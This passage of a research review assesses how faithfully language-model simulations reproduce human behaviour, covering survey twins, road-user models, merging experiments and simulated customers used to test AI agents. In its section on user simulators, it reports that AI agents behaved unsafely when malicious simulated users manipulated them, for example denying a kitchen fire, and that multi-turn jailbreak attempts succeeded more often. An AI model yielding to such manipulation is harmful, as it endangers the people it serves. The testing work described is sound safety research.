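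Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not, because it depends on how people differ from one another. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics might both give a rating of 3, while twins based on fuller data might give 3 and 5. Every rating is still off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. An analyst could use such twins to guess which residents are more likely to ignore an alarm, but not how likely any resident is to ignore it.

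Much of the difficulty seems to be that the 500 earlier answers contain little information about how a person will respond to something new. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Centaur, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, which the twins were not given, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

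This may also explain why rich personal data helped Park's agents so much more. The GSS asks about politics, religion, family and similar subjects, and someone who has talked about their life for two hours has probably revealed a lot about them. Peng and colleagues complained that they couldn't tell how much the original interviews and test questions overlapped. The revised study reports removing questions with substantial overlap, so answers leaking directly from the interviews are unlikely to explain the whole gain. But a fire at two in the morning is more like Peng's new studies than the GSS, so an interview about Rosa's life may reveal little about what she would do in one.

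### What the twins get wrong

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors. The most general is that the twins are too alike. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from its human counterpart's but by only 0.175 from the empty persona's.

A simulation that even slightly understates how much people vary can miss most of a danger. Suppose residents take an average of 6 minutes to leave a building, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the stairs fill with smoke after 10 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 residents will still be inside at that point. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes would predict only about 4 in every 1,000, and one with a standard deviation of 1 minute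 would predict about 3 in every 100,000.

The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They differed by only 0.132 from those of the demographic twins, so adding hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning had little effect. A test with 1,000 such twins therefore covers fewer kinds of people than it appears to.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A good average score can therefore hide poor results for the residents who were already least likely to be consulted about the evacuation plan.

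Peng and colleagues call another group of errors ideological. The twins trusted other people more than the people they simulated did, and they viewed technology more favourably. For example, they were more willing to accept algorithmic hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If simulated users trust machines too readily, a test of an automated warning system will overestimate how many people obey it. A test for harm caused by following bad advice could instead exaggerate the danger.

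The fifth pattern is the hyper-rationality that Park's team also found. In studies with factual questions, the twins tended to know all the answers. They did not reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding another option to a menu changes which of the original options people prefer. They showed no default effect (a tendency to stick with the preselected option) in a newly designed study, but a strong one in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the model had learned the published result. An analyst who checks a simulator against famous evacuation studies could be misled for the same reason.

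People cannot easily correct for these errors by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The real human effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

### Predicting the effects of a change

Simulations have done better at predicting the results of experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 simulate participants in each condition, and compared the average responses. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, which matched or beat people's forecasts.

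In 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised all the results.

This correlation is across experiments and the 0.197 for digital twins is across people, so the two can't be compared. Averaging cancels many of the errors about individuals, and subtracting one condition from the other cancels any error that the two share. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If every simulated effect were twice as large as the real one, the correlation would still be 1. In practice simulated effects tend to be too large, and in Park's revised study the interview and survey data removed only about half of the excess. A simulation might therefore be a reasonable way to choose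 which of two alarm messages to try first, but a poor way to estimate how many more people the better one would get out.

Later work has moved beyond surveys and GPT-4. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments economists had run in real-world settings, with 78% accuracy. The method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model matched the distributions of human responses 36% more closely than its base model did on studies left out of the training data.

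The experiments in Hewitt's archive are surveys, in which a participant reads something and responds. In an evacuation, each person's response changes what the next person sees. Zheng and colleagues found that simulations tended to do worse as causal chains grew longer, so simulations that do well on surveys may not do as well on evacuations.

### Better individuals, worse populations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* that making each simulated person more accurate often fails to produce an accurate population. They tested eleven models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on Chinese social-media reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. As they gave three of the models more facts about each person, they measured the share of individuals whose answer the model got right.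 They also measured total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the overall distribution to match the real one.

In 26% of the steps, one score improved while the other got worse. The immigration question gives an example, with one of the Qwen models:

| Answer | Real people | With 12.5% of the profile | With 25% of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
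| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With the extra facts, the number of correct individual answers rose by about 9%, but the total variation distance also rose, from about 20% to 22%. The model gave "quite good" more often, and "very good" fell to a third of its real frequency. Someone who tunes a simulator for individual accuracy could therefore underrepresent people with extreme views without noticing, and in a safety test those might be the people who refuse to leave.

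Adding more simulated people doesn't eliminate the error. As Wang and colleagues increased the number, the error fell until there were around 50 to 100 simulated people, then levelled off well above zero. The error from sampling real people's answers kept shrinking towards zero. An analyst who runs 10,000 simulated residents will therefore get a very precise estimate that may still be wrong.

The choice of facts also matters more than their number. On the three survey questions, the most informative fifth of the facts contained about half of the predictive information. Knowing whether Rosa can manage the stairs is probably more useful for simulating her in a fire than a long personality questionnaire. But Wang and colleagues needed the real answers to work out which facts were informative, and an analyst planning for a new emergency doesn't have those answers.

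### Days in an office and months on an app

Surveys record a single moment, while many safety questions depend on what people do over hours or weeks. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office for a working week with 11 cameras. They labelled 43 hours of activity with six categories, such as using a computer, having a meal and being out of the room. They then used three language models to simulate the five people who appeared most often.

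The simulated workers divided their time between activities unrealistically, and describing each person in the prompt instead of giving only a name and pronouns made little difference. The match became far closer when the researchers chose activities using statistics from the recordings, such as how often each person went from the computer to a conversation. Some of that improvement came from reusing the same data, because the recordings were also the benchmark.

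Even then, the simulated days did not match real ones. Real workers changed activity about 27 times a day. Simulated workers with personas made 11 to 15 fewer changes, and those driven by the statistics made 32 to 38 more. Every method also made each person's days too similar, especially the methods that allocated time most accurately. On a measure of how much a person's days differ, real workers scored 0.097 and simulated ones scored between 0.018 and 0.064.

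The study covered only five people in one office, so the exact figures may not generalise. But the simulated workers' lack of variation would matter in an evacuation study. If a simulated worker spends every afternoon at her desk, the analyst won't learn what happens if the alarm rings while she is in the back meeting room. Cheng and colleagues also found that errors looked smaller when they averaged over all five people, so a realistic average day doesn't show that the simulation reproduces any individual's day well.

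*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset of 2.12 million interactions, recorded over three months from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The interactions covered videos, live streams, adverts, shopping and searches. Given a user's history and a new situation, a model had to predict what the user did next, such as liking a video, buying something or complaining to customer service.

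The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the same tasks, so the records contained information that the models weren't using. Giving the models longer histories did not reliably help, but one model's ability to tell which actions a user would take fell almost to chance when the user's history was removed or replaced with someone else's. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

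The simulated users were also too active, too similar to one another and too pleasant. Real users took fewer than 10% of the opportunities to like, share or buy something, and the simulators overestimated engagement by 40–60%. To measure similarity, Chen, Xu and colleagues divided the typical difference within one user's behaviour by the typical difference between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real people, who were easy to tell apart, and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users. In customer-service chats, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while simulated ones stayed neutral or positive.

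If simulated people respond to nearly everything, a warning that most real users would scroll past will look effective.

### People who make too few mistakes

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tested whether simulated people make human mistakes. They gave 473 adults personality questionnaires, two written scenarios and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One such puzzle is how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27, but a hole contains no dirt. The researchers then ran simulated populations on four models, with prompts that stated each person's personality and how reflective they were.

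The simulated people's answers to the questionnaires closely followed the personalities in their prompts, but their answers to the puzzles did not. There were two sets of puzzles, with four questions each. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person got full marks on both sets, including those whose prompts described them as unreflective. With the other three models, between 49% and 85% got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of real people.

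Simulated people can match real people's average error rate without matching how errors are spread among individuals. On one set of puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, exactly the rate the researchers estimated for people who hadn't seen the puzzles before. But half of its simulated people made no mistakes, and most of the rest got nearly everything wrong. Only 20% scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of real people. A safety test needs people in this middle group, who usually get things right but occasionally slip.

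Turning reasoning off removed most of the tempting, human-like wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Perhaps these models need the extra steps to work out what an unreflective person would say. Reasoning wasn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave one such answer in 2,400 responses across two reasoning settings.

The written scenarios are closer to real safety problems. In one, a person has medical advice about a medication and sees conflicting claims on social media. The simulated people were far more likely than real ones to consult regulators and official guidance and to express worry. In six of the seven runs, 96–99% of responses mentioned worry in most or all groups of simulated people. Weatherhead and colleagues looked for 15 behaviours across both scenarios. In every run, 8 to 11 of these were more common among simulated people than real ones by at least 20 percentage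 points.

These errors make a system look safer than it is whenever its safety depends on people checking things for themselves. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about a medication and every simulated patient looks up the official guidance before acting, the test will record no harm. Re-weighting the population, as Paglieri and colleagues suggest, helps only if at least one simulated person makes the mistake, and nobody in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 populations thought the hole contained any dirt.

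## Do simulated road users behave like real ones?

Traffic models learn from recordings made by cars fitted with sensors, which log the path of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian around them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has released a collection of these recordings for research. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) reports that the collection has 486,995 scenes for training alone. Each scene lasts about nine seconds and gives each road user's position ten times a second.

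### Traffic as a sequence of tokens

A motion model can treat these paths much as a language model treats text. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) builds on a widely used model of this kind called SMART. SMART represents each path as a series of half-second pieces, called motion tokens, chosen from a fixed list of short movements such as seven metres straight ahead or four metres curving left. In training, the model learns to predict each road user's next token from the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements.

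To simulate traffic, a program draws a token for every road user according to the model's probabilities, advances the simulation by half a second, and repeats. Sixteen rounds produce eight seconds of traffic.

An analyst who wants to test an automated car lets the car's own software choose its moves and leaves everyone else to the motion model. Let aₜ be the car's position at step t, wₜ the positions of all the other road users, "past" everyone's positions before step t, and c the map and the recorded start of the scene. The probability of a whole rollout is then

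p(a₁…a_T, w₁…w_T | c) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | past, c) · p(wₜ | past, c),

where π is the car's software and the last term is the traffic model. Within a single step, neither side can see what the other is doing. A simulated pedestrian therefore notices that the car has braked only at the next step. In return, the analyst can install a new version of the software without changing the pedestrians.

### Why small errors grow

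A motion model in a rollout has to continue from its own earlier predictions, as Centaur does when it plays on its own. If the simulated car takes a bend slightly wide, it ends up closer to the kerb than most recorded drivers got. The model has few examples of what drivers do from there, so its next prediction is less reliable and may take the car wider still.

The number of bad moves in a rollout depends heavily on whether the model recovers from its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a bad move at each step. If it always recovers by the next step, each road user makes 0.16 bad moves on average in an eight-second rollout. If it never recovers, the average is 1.3, about eight times as many. Doubling the rollout length doubles the first figure but nearly quadruples the second.

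*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports this kind of drift in a motion model trained only on recorded paths. By the eighth second, the model's simulated road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as the real ones.

One remedy is to let the model stray from the recorded path during training. A method called CAT-K has the model generate several likely next moves, picks the one closest to the recorded path, and trains the model to continue from there. Ahmadi and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on the whole rollout. They run several rollouts of the same scene and recalculate the group's realism score with each one left out. They reward a rollout if leaving it out lowers the score more than leaving out the others does.

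This raised SMART's realism score from 0.7824 to 0.7867. In a separate comparison, Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and its score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786, so training simulated drivers to be careful evidently doesn't necessarily make them more realistic.

### The Sim Agents Challenge

These scores come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the leading public test of simulated traffic. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each entrant gets a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. Each version covers every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, including the car that made the recording.

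Real traffic could have continued in many ways, but the recording shows only one of them. The challenge therefore measures how likely the recorded future is, given the spread of simulated ones. It uses ten measures:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Movement | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest road user, time to collision |
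| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light |

For each measure, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the share that fall in the same bin as the real value. If a quarter of a cyclist's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the real speed, the likelihood is 0.25. The program combines likelihoods across moments and road users with a geometric mean, so 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4 rather than 0.5. This penalises a simulator heavily for missing something that a real person did. The final realism score is a weighted average of the ten results. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than distance to other road users because they are safety-critical failures.

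Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, report some of the highest scores so far. The table sets two of them beside Lu and colleagues' figures for a model in which everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity and for the recorded driving itself:

| Simulator | Realism | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |
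| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| Recorded driving | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |

On Waymo's metric, AutoWorld's score is about 89% of the way from the constant-velocity score to the score for recorded driving. This comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues took the last row of the table from a 2024 paper, and Waymo changed the metric in 2025. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, an established simulator with hand-written rules.

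An exact copy of the recording scores 0.8330 rather than 1, because the bins pool values from all of a road user's moments, and a car that speeds up has values in several bins. But 0.8330 isn't a sensible target either, because a perfect simulator would score below it. Such a simulator would produce the full variety of things people might have done, and most of those would differ from what they did on that occasion. Nobody knows how much lower its score would be.

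The best models may already be close to that unknown limit, since six of those in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison score within 0.002 of one another. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may also be levelling off because the metric no longer detects the remaining faults. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, though its *Challenges* says the leaderboards are still open.

### Two language models try to merge

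The Sim Agents score covers thousands of scenes but doesn't show which human habits a simulator has captured. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) looked closely at one manoeuvre to find out whether a general language model with no training on the task could stand in for a human driver.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which pairs of people shared a driving simulator. Each person controlled one car, seen from above, on a track shaped like an upside-down Y. The two cars came out of tunnels and approached a point where their lanes joined. Neither had right of way. The drivers couldn't steer or talk to each other, so they had to settle who went first by speeding up or slowing down. The experiment had 11 starting conditions, which varied the cars' speeds and how far ahead one would be at the merge if neither changed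 speed.

Mohammad and colleagues recreated the track and put OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in control of both cars. A separate copy of the model drove each one. Once a second, a program sent the model:

- the speeds of both cars and the distances between them and to the merge
- the last two seconds of both cars' movements
- the model's previous plan
- instructions to avoid collisions, behave like a human, keep a cautious distance and keep reassessing

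The model returned a decision to go first or yield, a short explanation, and 20 acceleration values for the next four seconds. The program carried out the first second of the plan, then prompted the model again. Each model drove every starting condition ten times, which gave 110 trials to compare with 962 human ones.

The researchers checked for five patterns in the human driving and compared four other figures:

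| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bigger projected lead makes going first more likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With the same lead, being faster makes going first less likely | Yes | No | No |
| A bigger projected lead goes with a wider gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap doesn't depend on the difference in speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drivers adjust their acceleration now and then, not continuously | Yes | Yes | Yes |
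| Trials ending in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials where both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Both models reproduced four patterns out of five, which is impressive for programs that had never seen the human data. The pattern they missed concerns speed. To measure it, Mohammad and colleagues fitted the equation

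log-odds that the left car goes first = β₀ + β₁h + β₂Δv,

where h is the left car's projected lead and Δv is how much faster it starts. For people, β₀ was −0.30 and β₂ was −3.30. Suppose the two cars are due to reach the merge together and the left one is 0.8 m/s faster. The log-odds are −0.30 − 3.30 × 0.8 = −2.94, so the left driver goes first about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives about 50% for o3 and 86% for Gemini.

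The human result may come from people letting the car that is visibly in front go first. When two cars are due to arrive together, that is the slower car, because the faster one must have started further back. Gemini tended to let the faster car go first, so an automated car that learned to merge among drivers simulated by Gemini would wrongly predict that the slower driver will yield.

The two models also failed in opposite directions on safety. o3 never crashed, but it left more than twice the human gap, and both of its drivers nearly always changed speed. A pushy automated car would look safe in traffic made up of such drivers, because everybody else would give way. Gemini crashed nine times as often as humans did, even though its average gap, which covers only merges completed without a collision, was within a centimetre of theirs.

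### Changing one line of the prompt

Mohammad and colleagues then removed seven parts of the prompt, one at a time. Without the reminder of its previous plan, o3 showed all five human patterns, while Gemini's total fell from four to two. When the models no longer had to declare whether they would go first or yield, o3 again showed all five, but Gemini showed only three and its collision rate rose to 38%.

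Some prompt changes had the opposite effect to what one might expect. Gemini's collision rate fell from 25% to 15% without the instruction to behave like a human. Without the instruction to keep reassessing the situation, o3's decision to go first no longer depended on its projected lead. None of the seven changes made Gemini respond to speed as humans do.

An analyst could use results like these to tune a prompt, but only where human data exist to tune it against. The best prompt for one model was among the worst for the other, so the analyst would have to repeat the tuning for each new model. The study is also limited by its one-dimensional track, the perfect information given to the models, and the use of only one sampling temperature. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may drive differently. The human participants were in no danger, which may partly explain their collision rate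 of nearly 3%.

### Language models against motion models

None of these studies tested a general language model and a motion model on the same human merging data, so the two can't be ranked directly. Other evidence about language models as drivers is also scarce. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a search for work since 2024 in which language models directly controlled several vehicles in a closed-loop physical simulation. Only one of the 11 candidates met all the criteria.

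Motion models have a stronger case than language models for simulating everyday traffic. They learn from real movements, have a public benchmark, and predict all road users' movements together. A language model gets a written summary of the scene, which Mohammad and colleagues suggest may be why theirs couldn't weigh a lead against a difference in speed.

The advantage of a language model is that an analyst can describe a situation for which no recordings exist, such as drivers approaching a junction where the signals have failed. A language model may also be useful for directing a separate motion generator. In some systems, it turns a written request into instructions for the generator, which then produces the paths.

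Motion models can be hard to direct without such help. Lu and colleagues gave their model separate controls for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. An early version was rewarded for keeping speed down and did so mainly by stopping, which left 76% of the steered road users stalled. The final version kept 95% of real speed under the same control. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes simulated drivers with settings such as "aggressive" and "cautious". The aggressive drivers tended to drive faster and overtake more, but both kinds sometimes failed to follow their setting.

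### From ordinary traffic to near-crashes

Safety analysts care most about the moments just before a crash, but those moments barely affect a realism score. If one scene in 10,000 contains a near-crash, and a simulator that normally scores 0.79 scores zero in those scenes, its overall score would fall by only 0.00008. That is less than the difference between first and second place in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' table.

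The collision measure also penalises unrealistic collisions only lightly. If a real cyclist crossed a junction unharmed but the simulated one is hit in 3 of 32 rollouts, the likelihood for that measure is still about 0.91. The challenge leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation begins, such as a previously unseen child who runs out from behind a parked van.

A simulator can score higher on realism than another and still have a worse collision rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had a realism score of 0.755. Simulated drivers that had learned mostly by practising against copies of themselves, with a little human data to keep them human-like, scored 0.725 but had a better collision rate.

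Simulated road users also have to respond to a car they don't control. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this on nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, by having a separate program drive the car. With a rule-based program, the car's collision rate was 10% among AutoWorld's road users and 35% among those of an earlier simulator, Nexus. With a learned program, the rates were 13% and 38%.

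Real drivers hardly ever crash in any given eight seconds, so even AutoWorld's crash rates are far too high. When a car crashes in such a simulation, the engineers can't tell straight away whether their software made a mistake or the simulated driver did something no person would do. If they assume the simulated driver was to blame, they may dismiss a real fault.

Part of the problem is that a recorded path doesn't show what the driver could see. A driver may slow down before a blind junction because a wall hides the side road. A model given only the paths learns that cars slow down there, but not why. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users, a model using only paths had a collision rate of 58%. Adding laser scans of the surroundings reduced this to 43%, and AutoWorld, which also predicts how the scanned scene will change, reached 15%. Many near-crashes involve someone who comes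 into view late, so this improvement is more relevant to safety than AutoWorld's tiny lead in the Sim Agents scores.

Timing also matters more in an emergency. Ahmadi and colleagues note that half-second tokens may make simulated road users slow to respond in fast-changing traffic. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. The merging study asked its language models for a new plan only once a second, and the same car would travel about 14 metres between plans.

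Near-crashes are also rare in the training data. Every moment of driving provides evidence about speed and acceleration, and Lu and colleagues found that their model responded much more strongly to the controls for these than to the control for safety. Engineers can make up for the shortage by deliberately searching for dangerous scenes, but creating a scene doesn't reveal how a real driver would react in it.

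A direct test would give the simulator the seconds before each of many recorded near-crashes, then compare its drivers with the real ones on when they braked, how hard they braked, and whether they swerved. None of the results above includes that comparison. Until someone makes it, a high realism score is good evidence about ordinary traffic but weak evidence about how many crashes an automated car would have.

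### What regulators require

Carmakers already use simulation to support their safety claims, and regulators have begun to ask for evidence that the simulations are credible. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria". They must also supplement simulation with tests on tracks and real roads, and keep monitoring their vehicles after release. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

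The rules consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle law, lists the first as UN Regulation 185. Both depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on this argument, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could therefore cite a good realism score but would still have to argue that it applies to the conflicts its cars will face.

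The rules also require an automated car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Simulated drivers can therefore provide the standard for the car in addition to the traffic around it. If o3 simulated the other drivers, its caution would hide dangerous behaviour by the automated car, and the same caution would make the standard too strict if o3 were used to set it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", the software used for simulated tests. It lists the components of a credibility assessment and specifies how the manufacturer must document them. Its traffic scenarios include another vehicle cutting in, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the car in front changes lane. An engineer can script both without a generative model, but the result of a cut-in still depends on what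 the other driver does next.

The Commission amended this regulation in March 2026, with effect from 24 March. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* says the amendment opens mass-market approval to cars that park themselves. Under the small-series scheme, manufacturers could register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law.

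Officials are still working out how much proof is enough. A UN group was due to refine its guidance on the new global rules, including advice on evidence, in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate UN workshop discussed whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, using an approach based on Regulation 185. The workshop left several issues open, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and participants proposed meeting again in January.

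## Do simulated users expose the failures real users meet?

Developers often test chatbots and agents (language models that can use software tools, such as a booking system) by having another language model play the customer. The tester gives this simulated user a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and often a few personal details. The simulated user writes a message, the tested system replies or calls a tool, and they take turns until the conversation ends. A fixed rule or a third model then scores the result. A rule might check that the shop's database ends up in the right state, while a model might read the transcript and compare it with a list of possible harms.

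*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used this loop to look for safety failures. Its 132 scenarios, some new and some adapted, cover fields such as healthcare, finance and education. In one, smoke is coming from the kitchen of a home run by an AI agent, and the simulated user's goal is to convince the agent that there is no fire. The agent can't see the user's goal, the user can't see the agent's tools, and only the evaluator sees the checklist of safe and risky outcomes. GPT-4o played the user, simulated the tools' responses and did the scoring.

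Some simulated users were malicious, and others were benign but might give vague instructions. Each of the 12 tested models had 660 conversations, with five users per scenario, and behaved unsafely in 49% to 71% of them, depending on the model. Those figures come from older models in scenarios designed to cause trouble, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Single-message tests can miss some of these failures. On one set of well-known jailbreak prompts, GPT-4-turbo failed up to three times as often when the malicious user could keep trying.

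Benign simulated users, by contrast, sometimes gave the agent information that helped it avoid a mistake. If real users wouldn't volunteer that information, the test will pass an agent that goes on to cause harm.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues had people check 100 of the conversations. The simulated users were believable in 92%, and the simulated tools made no critical errors in 94%. The automated evaluator was 90% accurate against domain experts. They still warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. But simulated users can be believable, like the characters in Park's town, without behaving as real users do.

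### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 simulators do the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

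The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Testing with that simulator would give a failure rate of 22.2%, compared with 36.4% with real people.

Differences in the transcripts may explain this. One human customer who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried a username and then couldn't identify the order. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking and the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for being unsure, asked for help, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just questioned.

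### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Much of it comes from counting features of the users' messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of people's. Its politeness score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

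Averaging such scores gives four behavioural parts, D₁ to D₄. The index combines these with two others:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

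DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another:

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| How they share information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
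| Agent's success rate, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent, 100(1 − MAE) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, while the agent's success rate accounts for only about 4%. The overall index could therefore mislead a tester who only wants to know how often an agent completes its tasks. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was only 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. However, the agent's success rates with Claude as the simulated user may match those with real users for the wrong reasons, and if so, they might stop matching when the developer changes the agent.

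More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent being tested did worse with these four models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-play instructions.

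Newer specialised models have done better. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a version of the index that leaves out the ratings. People score 91.75 on this version, and DeepSeek-V3.1's score would be 76.4 if calculated the same way. GPT-5.5, a much newer general-purpose model, scored only slightly higher, at 76.69. Two small models trained to simulate users scored 80.17 and 80.44, which closes about a quarter of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people.

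Telling the simulator to be more difficult didn't work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the share showing emotion fell. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

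### Problems with the scores and the comparison

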